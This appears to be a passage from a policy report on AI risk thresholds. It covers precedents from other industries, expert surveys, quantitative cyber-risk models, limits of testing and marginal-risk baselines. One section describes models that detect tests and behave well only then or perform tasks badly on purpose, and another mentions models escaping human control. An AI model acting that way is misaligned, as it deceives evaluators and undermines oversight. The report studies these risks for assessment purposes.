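Kent considered the objection that a limit based only on deaths ignores the benefits of the experiment. He partly agreed, but replied that benefits could at most justify a risk and could never make it negligible. He also considered the objection that people already live with natural dangers, so a new risk might be acceptable if it is smaller than those. The probability that an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth is about one in 100 million a year. A limit set at that level would allow AI ten million times more risk than Kent's first limit. But the same argument would apply to every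 new technology, and a hundred technologies at that limit would together be 100 times as dangerous as the asteroid.

| Source | Harm | Limit | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | Damage to critical infrastructure with a model's help | 10% | Year | Example |
| Campos and colleagues | $500 million of economic damage | 1% | Year | Fictional example |
| Raman and colleagues | Loss of control as AI speeds up AI research | Increase of z% | None given | Template for others to complete |
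| *Affirmative safety* and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* | Reactor core damage, cited as a model for AI | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year | American nuclear benchmark |
| *Taking control* | Increased cancer risk near a reactor, cited as a model for AI | 0.1% | None given | Misreading of an American nuclear goal |
| Compton, as reported by Kent | Ignition of the atmosphere by a bomb test | 3 in 1,000,000 | The tests | Apparently a personal judgement |
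| Kent | Death of everyone alive, from any cause | Far below 10⁻¹⁵ | Year | British radiation policy, scaled by deaths |
| Kent | The same, counting future people | Far below 10⁻²² | Year | The same, scaled by present and future lives |

### Stretching the British criterion to eight billion deaths

The British criterion for chemical plants shows how much depends on the method of scaling. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. An assessor could extend it to an event that kills all eight billion people in at least two ways, and could also use the British limit for individuals:

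1. Draw an FN line with a slope of −1, on which ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. Eight billion is 160 million times 50, so divide one in 5,000 by 160 million. The limit is 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, or once in 800 billion years.
2. Draw the line with a slope of −2, as the Dutch did, so that ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. Divide by 160 million twice. The limit is about 8 × 10⁻²¹ a year.
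3. Take the limit of one in 10,000 a year for a person who lives near a plant. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk is simply the probability of the event, so the limit is 10⁻⁴.

| Rule | Yearly limit for killing everyone | Average deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit | 10⁻⁴ | 800,000 |
| FN line, slope −1 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| FN line, slope −2 | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | Less than one in ten billion |

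The strictest and loosest results differ by a factor of more than ten million billion, although all three start from limits that the same British regulator published. They differ because they rest on different judgements about how the badness of a disaster grows with its size.

The individual limit caps the risk to each person, however many people would die together. With a slope of −1, every death counts equally, so a disaster that kills ten times as many people is ten times as bad. With a slope of −2, it is 100 times as bad. Someone might choose a slope of −2 because a society that loses 50 people can look after the survivors and rebuild, whereas one that loses most of its people may not recover. None of the three rules counts people who would never be born, and counting them would make the limit stricter still.

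An estimated yearly extinction risk of one in a million would therefore be one-hundredth of the individual limit but 800,000 times the limit set by the gentler FN line. An assessor who reported only that AI "meets" or "breaches" the British standard would be hiding the choice of limit that determined the result.

The individual limit has an even stranger result for a disaster that kills only some people. If a pandemic killed ten million people and everyone were equally exposed, each person would have a one in 800 chance of dying in it, so the limit would allow such a pandemic about once every 12 years. Very few people would call that tolerable. The gentler FN line would allow it once in a billion years. Individual limits work for chemical plants because each plant endangers only its few neighbours.

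The FN results have weaknesses too. HSE doubted that the 50-death criterion was valid even for a dam burst, so extending it to the whole world goes far beyond its purpose. The criterion also applies to a single site, and a country has many. If a country had 1,000 sites at the limit, and a regulator allowed AI as much risk as all of them together, the first result would be 1,000 times looser, but still only about one in a billion a year. That is far below any probability that Campos and colleagues use in their examples, and a developer might be unable to show that its risk was that low.

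### Who could choose

If the choice of slope is a value judgement, somebody needs the authority to make it. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who that should be. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, GovAI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, invited 379 people in autumn 2024. Of these, 268 were members of the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were other AI researchers. In total, 166 people took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

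| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts clearly supported panels but were much less sure how a panel should set a risk threshold. They mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), but agreed somewhat more strongly that limits from other industries may not suit AI (0.82). They were neutral about Starr's approach of inferring a limit from the risks people take in everyday life (−0.02). They were also neutral on whether a company should be barred from releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00), mainly because they distrusted the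 estimates. Most wanted separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

The sample limits what these ratings can show, because about a fifth of the participants worked in the private sector and three-fifths lived in the United States, Britain or France. The researchers also warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Raman and colleagues cite an earlier expert survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent also agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

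The public had a smaller part, through an online consultation that the OECD ran from July to October 2024. Forty-five people took part, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey. Twelve respondents stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. One comment on risk thresholds was that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". People who choose to comment on an OECD website aren't representative of the public, and neither the consultation's six questions nor the expert survey asked how much risk respondents would tolerate.

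In the expert survey, the public came last among six groups that might contribute to setting thresholds, with 0.66 against 1.43 for academic and research institutions. Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to leave the evidence question to specialists, but a weaker reason to leave them the tolerance question. People can have a view on whether a disaster that kills a million people is worse than a million separate deaths without knowing how a jailbreak works.

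A useful study of public tolerance would have to ask about that kind of choice. Researchers could describe pairs of disasters of different sizes and ask how much rarer people want the larger one to be. The answers would suggest a slope. To help account for future lives, Kent proposes asking whether it would be far worse if everybody died than if almost everybody did. In 2003 he doubted that the public had debated this enough for anyone to know the majority view.

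Who counts as the public is also unsettled. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could withstand might be a catastrophe for a poor one. An American regulator could set a limit for an American developer, but a pandemic started with that developer's model would also kill people in other countries who had no say in the limit.

### Should companies name a number in the meantime?

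No regulator has set a limit, and companies keep releasing models. Campos and colleagues believe that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process and that, until they do, developers should consult the public and then state their own.

Their organisation, SaferAI, makes the fullest case for this in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which imagines two people discussing whether a set of safeguards is strict enough. One fears an attack that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5 per cent and finds that acceptable, because "the risk of inaction is at least as high". Their disagreement about safeguards is partly a disagreement about how much risk to tolerate. SaferAI argues that companies also judge how much risk is tolerable whenever they set a capability threshold, and that outsiders can't challenge that judgement if they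 can't see it.

The 5 per cent figure has no time period attached, which is a reason to make people write such figures down. If it were a yearly risk, it would be five million times the gentler FN line's limit for a million deaths. The second speaker might have good reasons for accepting that risk, but would at least have to explain them.

SaferAI adds two practical arguments. The first is that regulators would find it easier to impose a limit on risk than to keep rewriting capability thresholds as the technology changes. The second is that early nuclear risk estimates were poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism and helped to improve them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a similar view of a developer that promised only "appropriate" or "acceptable" risk. It scored the company 4 per cent on setting a risk tolerance and remarked that the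 company would be operating with a tolerance even if it did not state one.

The case against letting companies set the thresholds is that they have no right to make this decision for everyone else. Raman and colleagues write that the task "cannot be left to industry actors alone". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this has already happened, because promoters of AI have replaced publicly chosen safety goals with the logic of an arms race, which favours fast adoption and looser limits. The second speaker in SaferAI's conversation makes a similar argument. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues rejected letting companies alone set the thresholds, even temporarily.

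A company's risk limit could also outlast its purpose, as the decision about Canvey Island did. If the leading developers all published a limit of one in 1,000 on the yearly chance of some catastrophe, a future regulator might treat that level as normal and have to justify anything stricter.

Still, the companies are already deciding how much risk other people will bear, and withholding the amount doesn't return that decision to the public. The objection is weaker against requiring a company to disclose the risk it has accepted than against treating its number as permission, provided that the company sets the limit before seeing its own risk estimate and states the harm, the period and whether the limit covers one model or all of them. A legislature could then overrule a specific limit that it thought too high.

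## Whether an AI risk estimate can be checked against a limit

If a legislature set a limit on the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, an assessor would need to estimate the developer's risk accurately enough to tell whether it exceeded the limit. SaferAI has published some of the most detailed attempts at such estimates, all for cyberattacks.

### How a risk model is built

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. In one, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its web application, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The attack succeeds only if the gang completes every step below. Each percentage is the chance of completing that step without help from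 AI, assuming the earlier steps worked.

| Step | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through the web application | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Control the malware from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
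| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt files and disable backups | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives a 6.4 per cent chance that an attack succeeds. The researchers assumed that ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The expected damage is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

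The share of attacks that succeed would be 0.1 per cent if every step were at the value in the low column, and 43 per cent if every step were at the value in the high column. Both extremes are unlikely, because all nine estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. The researchers therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the results indicates the uncertainty in the total.

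The inputs came from incident reports, industry surveys and expert review, and some were poor. The researchers found figures for the average ransom ranging from about $550,000 to $2.73 million for slightly different periods. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that data are especially scarce for rare, costly attacks, and that attackers adapt to new defences, so models based on past incidents soon go out of date.

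### Asking experts what AI adds

To account for AI's effect, the researchers had to estimate how each figure would change if the gang had a model of a given ability. Nobody has measured this directly for most steps, so they asked experts to infer it from the model's scores on hacking tests.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had first tried this on a single step of a different attack. They asked how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware inside a large American company. Forecasters in another study had put the chance at 25 per cent without AI. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The remaining experts estimated what the chance would be if the group had an AI that could solve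 particular tasks from the Cybench hacking test.

For the hardest task, which had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, one discussion group gave final answers of 70, 70 and 75 per cent, and the other gave 38 and 38 per cent. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI this capable would help them greatly. The second group thought contest puzzles were too tidy to resemble real malware development, and that few criminals would know how to use the AI well.

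The five answers average 58 per cent, which is not close to what anyone in either group believed. The researchers concluded that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Experiments that compare attackers with and without AI would be more useful, because the experts agreed on the test results but disagreed about what they meant.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for the ransomware model, and nine took part. They gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. One expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline.

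Human experts worked on only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human ones. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

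With the AI available in late 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year for the damage from this one kind of attack, with one result in 20 below that range and one in 20 above it. The upper figure is about 200 times the lower. In WASH-1400's stated range for a reactor core melt, the upper figure was 25 times the lower, and its reviewers thought that range too narrow.

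An assessor could not compare this range with a limit such as the example from Campos and colleagues, a 1 per cent yearly chance of $500 million in damage. Each simulated total is an estimate of the average yearly loss from many separate attacks, including those that gangs would have carried out without AI. Well over 1 per cent of the totals exceed $500 million, but this doesn't show a breach, because the totals don't measure the chance of one large disaster or how much any particular developer's model contributed.

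The ransomware model also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, so it leaves out the developer's safeguards. The researchers suggest adding another factor, the probability that an attacker gets past those safeguards. An assessor of mitigations would care most about that factor. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten attackers from using the AI, they would remove about 90 per cent of the damage that AI adds, provided that the attackers couldn't switch to another model. The method also has trouble with kinds of attack that have never happened, because the baseline it multiplies is zero.

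### Would it be better to ask about the total?

A critic of SaferAI's method suggested that experts might do better if researchers described an AI model and asked how much damage it would cause. Attacks would probably become more frequent if they became more profitable, and companies would spend more on defence if their losses grew. Experts can allow for both when they estimate total damage, whereas SaferAI's risk model treats the factors as independent and keeps defences fixed. The critic also argued that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, the researchers' choice of risk model has only hidden the disagreement.

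Krys, a researcher at SaferAI, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree. A total also doesn't show which factors drive the risk. But Krys admitted that combining the answers to the narrow questions might lose whatever accuracy had been gained by asking them. SaferAI had not yet compared the two methods or checked its models against real incidents.

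Both kinds of estimate are useful to an assessor. The detailed model is easier to audit because someone can challenge each figure in it, while the direct estimate may include effects that the model misses. If the direct estimate were ten times higher, the assessor could ask the experts what the model had left out.

### Three billion hours without a failure

A developer can avoid relying on expert judgement for common failures by testing a system many times and counting how often it fails, but the number of tests needed rises quickly as the permitted probability of failure falls.

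If each trial independently has the same chance p of failing, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. One failure in the n trials raises that bound to about 4.7/n.

| Limit to demonstrate | Trials needed without a failure |
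|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need about three billion hours of failure-free operation, or 340,000 years on one machine. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled that the one-in-a-billion-hours requirement had prompted the paper. Regulators have approved such software anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had certified the Airbus A320, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

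AI developers can run more trials than aircraft makers, because many people use the same model at once. If a chatbot held three billion conversations in three days and none led to a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per conversation would probably be below one in a billion. But a limit of one in a billion per conversation would be far too loose, because at a billion conversations a day it would allow an average of one catastrophe a day.

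For a yearly limit on catastrophes worldwide, each year counts as one trial. Four years without a catastrophe would show only that the yearly chance was below about 53 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/n rule is inaccurate for so few trials.) Even this bound assumes that the chance stayed the same while developers released more capable models.

The trials also have to resemble real use. If testers make 3,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and all fail, the chance of success is probably below one in 1,000 for attempts like theirs, but a real attacker may use a method the testers didn't think of. If one attempt succeeds and the developer fixes the flaw, the fixed system is a new one, so the testers can't simply continue the old count.

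### When the argument itself may be wrong

Since testing can't establish very low probabilities, developers have to argue for them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, of the University of Oxford, examined the reliability of such arguments in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is:

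P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The second term can easily be the larger one. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 100 chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
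|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. AI developers can make more serious mistakes. Within six months of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked the platforms where its filters were off.

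Ord and colleagues argue that when a report's risk estimate is extremely low, a flaw in the report is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that for moderate estimates, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme case of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole. In such a case, practically all the risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

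A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is one in 100 when both are flawed, the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. But if both arguments assume that the same filters work, one fault in the filters could defeat both, just as a power cut could stop two electric pumps in a reactor.

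Whether an assessor can show that a developer meets a limit therefore depends heavily on the limit. Suppose the risk of killing everyone is one in 100 if the developer's argument is flawed. Meeting the British limit for individuals, one in 10,000 a year, would then require the chance of a flaw to be below about one in 100. A careful review might support that. Meeting the gentler FN line's limit of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² would require the chance of a flaw to be below one in eight billion, and no reviewer could honestly vouch for that.

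### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a valve or a dike, an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. It might refuse a harmful request in the test but comply in real use, or perform a dangerous task badly so that testers underestimate its ability.

A result that looks strong can be much weaker if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 trials of a test for harmful behaviour. The 3/n rule puts its rate of misbehaviour below 0.3 per cent. But if the model suspected a test in 900 of those trials, and may have behaved well only for that reason, an assessor can rely on only the other 100, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent.

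That calculation is pessimistic, since a model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. It may also suspect a test in ordinary use, which would make the test more like real conditions than it seems. On the other hand, a model may suspect a test without revealing it. Testers can compare trials with and without suspicion, but 100 trials without it are too few to detect a small difference. The safety margin in the EU Code is meant to cover abilities that tests missed, but a developer can't easily decide how large a margin to allow for behaviour that a model may show only in tests.

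### What an assessor can use an estimate for

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on assessing risks in public, argues that people often have to work with rough, contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. An estimate too uncertain to show that a developer meets a limit can still help an assessor.

A risk estimate can help an assessor rank scenarios. In SaferAI's models, AI available in late 2025 raised the risk most for phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact figures but consider the models useful for deciding which risks to deal with first. An assessor should still treat the ranking cautiously, because it relies on simulated experts.

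An assessor can also use a model to see which assumptions matter. In the ransomware model, halving the chance of any one step halves the expected damage, so the assessor can ask which step a safeguard affects and what evidence supports the claimed reduction. If the answer depends on whether a hacking test predicts real attacks, as it did for the two groups in the pilot, the assessor can ask the developer to pay for an experiment.

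Finally, an estimate can show that a developer's claim to meet a limit is wrong, which is much easier than showing that it is right. A tester needs about 3,000 failed jailbreaks in a row to show that fewer than one in 1,000 succeed, but five successes in 100 attempts are enough to show that the rate is far higher. High estimates are also less sensitive to flawed arguments. If an argument puts a risk at one in ten, a one in 1,000 chance that it is flawed barely changes the result.

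Suppose a developer says that its yearly risk of killing everyone is within any reasonable limit, but a sound analysis puts that risk between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Even the low end is ten times the British limit for individuals, the loosest of the limits worked out for that outcome, so the assessor can reject the claim without deciding which limit is right. If the range were one in 100,000 to one in 100, the assessor could say that the risk exceeded both FN limits, but not whether it exceeded the individual limit.

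## Judging a mitigation against a baseline

An assessor who can't tell how large a risk is may still be able to tell whether it has grown. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose this approach for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. These organisations often can't check either one against known right answers, because outcomes come late, cost too much to establish or stay unknown. They can still compare the AI system with the existing process.

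Comparing a risk with a baseline is easier than estimating its absolute size because some of the unknowns cancel. If a new model raises each attacker's chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises by half, whether there are 10 attackers or 10,000.

### French trams and German railways

A French decree of 2017 applies this test to metros and trams. A new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one, or as comparable systems elsewhere. Engineers know the rule as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". (The decree says "at least equivalent", so French officials now call it GAME.)

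STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how a builder can show this by comparison:

1. Choose a reference system. It must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. The reference for a tram must be another tram, running in similar conditions.
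2. List every difference between the two systems, and justify the claim that the list is complete.
3. Compare the standards behind the reference system with today's, and close or justify any gaps.
4. Evaluate each difference, and add protection wherever the new system would be less safe.

An independent body evaluates the argument and the state approves it. The builder may offset a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another, but may not offset a higher risk of derailments with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians. It also may not claim credit for people who give up driving to take the tram, because STRMTG thinks this would inevitably reduce tram safety. A tram that is slightly more dangerous than existing trams but much safer than cars might therefore fail even if it would save lives overall.

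The French baseline is a system that has already worked well, because matching one that has proved unsafe is not enough. The baseline gets stricter as standards improve.

The comparison can't be made when nothing comparable exists. For such cases, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), which covers driverless road transport, requires a detailed risk analysis. Under the 2022 guide, that analysis must show that the system meets a safety objective fixed beforehand. A builder with a new design that has no comparable system therefore still needs a limit, which AI assessors lack.

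The German rule of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) can be applied without a comparable system. Global Railway Review describes it as a limit on the risk to an individual. Its baseline is the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15. This rate is usually quoted as 2 in 10,000 a year, and the permitted increase as 1 in 100,000. An assessor estimates the yearly chance that the new system kills a given user and compares it with the permitted increase. For a commuter who makes 500 journeys a year, the limit is one death in 50 million journeys.

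MEM, like the Dutch limit for chemical plants, is a share of the lowest natural death rate. Both are in effect fixed risk limits, so an assessor has to estimate the risk itself to apply them. Like the American limit on damage to a reactor core, they also cover one system at a time, so the total risk can still grow.

### One safeguard, four baselines

AI developers call the added risk marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, consider it a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than the total. But the result depends on the baseline, and developers and testers use several:

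- A world without modern AI. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023.
- Existing tools. Amazon's 2025 framework compares a model with public research and tools such as internet search. Microsoft's also counts AI models that anyone can download.
- The developer's own earlier model. Britain's AI Security Institute used this baseline in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
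- Rivals' models.

Suppose a new model has a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. In this invented example, 3 per cent of would-be attackers who use the model end up with a workable plan when the filter is on, compared with 6 per cent when it is off. The assessor will accept an increase of half a percentage point over the baseline.

| Baseline | Attackers with a workable plan | Change, filter on | Change, filter off | Verdict |
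|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1% | +2 points | +5 points | The filter is too weak |
| Existing tools, including older downloadable models | 2% | +1 point | +4 points | The filter is too weak |
| The developer's earlier model | 2.8% | +0.2 points | +3.2 points | The filter is adequate |
| A rival's new model with no filter | 6% | −3 points | None | The filter is unnecessary |

The model, the filter and the attackers are the same in every row. Attackers can still use the rival's model, so the minus sign in the last row doesn't mean that the new model makes anyone safer.

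Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI (for instance by assuming the technology of 2023), from post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers don't consistently specify which they are using, so an assessor may have to find this out before checking anything else.

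Even a baseline of rivals' models is ambiguous. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should also include the company's own current models, or models that rivals are expected to release. If it included expected releases, every company could behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has one of the most detailed clauses. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards against the same danger, on four conditions:

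- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause. In it, Anthropic argued that lowering its own safeguards in such a case would add little risk, and promised to press the US government to regulate.

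The version in force since July 2026 contains no such clause. Its appendix on competitors describes when Anthropic must do more. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. If one competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

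This is less of a tightening than it seems, because Anthropic also dropped the promise that the old clause made an exception to. In the 2025 policy, it promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever others did. The new policy says that no company can sensibly promise this alone, because if a careful developer paused, careless ones might carry on without it. Anthropic still plans to keep its weapons filters at least as strong as they are now, regardless of competitors. It can also still use the risks posed by rivals to justify going ahead. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report.

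The reasoning behind these clauses is somewhat persuasive. A costly filter protects few people if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. But Williams and colleagues point out that, for misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

In the invented example, suppose only half of the attackers know about the rival's unfiltered model, and the rest use the developer's. With the developer's filter on, 4.5 per cent of all attackers get a workable plan. Removing the supposedly unnecessary filter raises this to 6 per cent, an increase of a third.

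The argument is even weaker for other dangers. If a model gives bad health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever rivals are doing. If each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

An assessor would also have trouble checking the facts, because a rival may keep some of its safeguards secret or exaggerate what its model can do. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's model.

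French tram builders can't use this kind of argument, because they get no credit for replacing more dangerous journeys. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They find similar reasoning in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several others already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

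Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because the scenario could still occur with the other one. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies the definition, but they describe a parallel in law. A worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine operator could argue that its own negligence made no difference, yet courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

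### How small increases add up

If the baseline moves with each release, risk can rise a lot without any release failing the test. Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe starts at 10 in 100,000, and the test allows each new model to add up to 10 per cent to the risk of the last. After n releases, the risk could reach 10 × 1.1ⁿ in 100,000.

| Releases | Yearly risk, per 100,000 | Increase over the last model | Increase over the start |
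|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 15 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 21 | 10% | 114% |
| 12 | 31 | 10% | 214% |
| 24 | 98 | 10% | 885% |

The risk has tripled after 12 releases and grown almost tenfold after 24. If five companies took turns releasing models, each using the riskiest model so far as its baseline, the twelfth release would come in the third round.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. That slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If each release could add 1 in 100,000 to the risk, the risk would still more than double after 12 releases. To state an amount, the assessor also needs to know things that the comparison was supposed to cancel out, such as how many attackers there are.

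Williams and colleagues warn that safeguards could also weaken suddenly, if one developer abandons its own and the others quickly follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow the weakening of its own safeguards, but the least careful company would still determine how far OpenAI could weaken them.

### Fixing the baseline

The simplest remedy is a baseline with a fixed date. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts such historical standards with assessments of the risk that each new model adds. If risk were measured from the starting point, only the first release in the table would pass a 10 per cent limit. But a developer might have to pay for safeguards against help that attackers can already get elsewhere. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to test as it ages, because researchers have to find out what people could do with tools that hardly anyone still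 uses.

Companies could also share a baseline, and European railways offer a precedent. According to an EU decision on EUR-Lex, the first common safety targets for railways should reflect each country's existing performance, so that safety would not decline in any country. For AI, a shared baseline would stop each developer from choosing the comparison that suited it best. It would not limit the total added risk unless the companies also shared an allowance for that risk. If five companies each added a risk of 1 in 100,000 to the same baseline, they would together add 5 in 100,000.

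Finally, a developer can state the absolute risk alongside the marginal one. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. An added risk of 1 in 100,000 is less reassuring when the industry-wide risk is 1 in 100. Industry-wide risk is much harder to establish than marginal risk, though METR has reviewed one claim about it. Alaga and Chen want developers to go further and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, but that again requires somebody to decide when the risk is unacceptable.

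### A baseline that nobody accepted

A comparison can settle whether a safeguard keeps a model from making a particular danger worse, provided that the developer names the baseline and the assessor can measure the risk both at that baseline and with the safeguard in place. It can help determine whether the risk is tolerable only if society has already accepted the baseline. French officials have approved the tram used as a baseline, and it has a good record. No comparable authority has accepted the risk from today's AI models.

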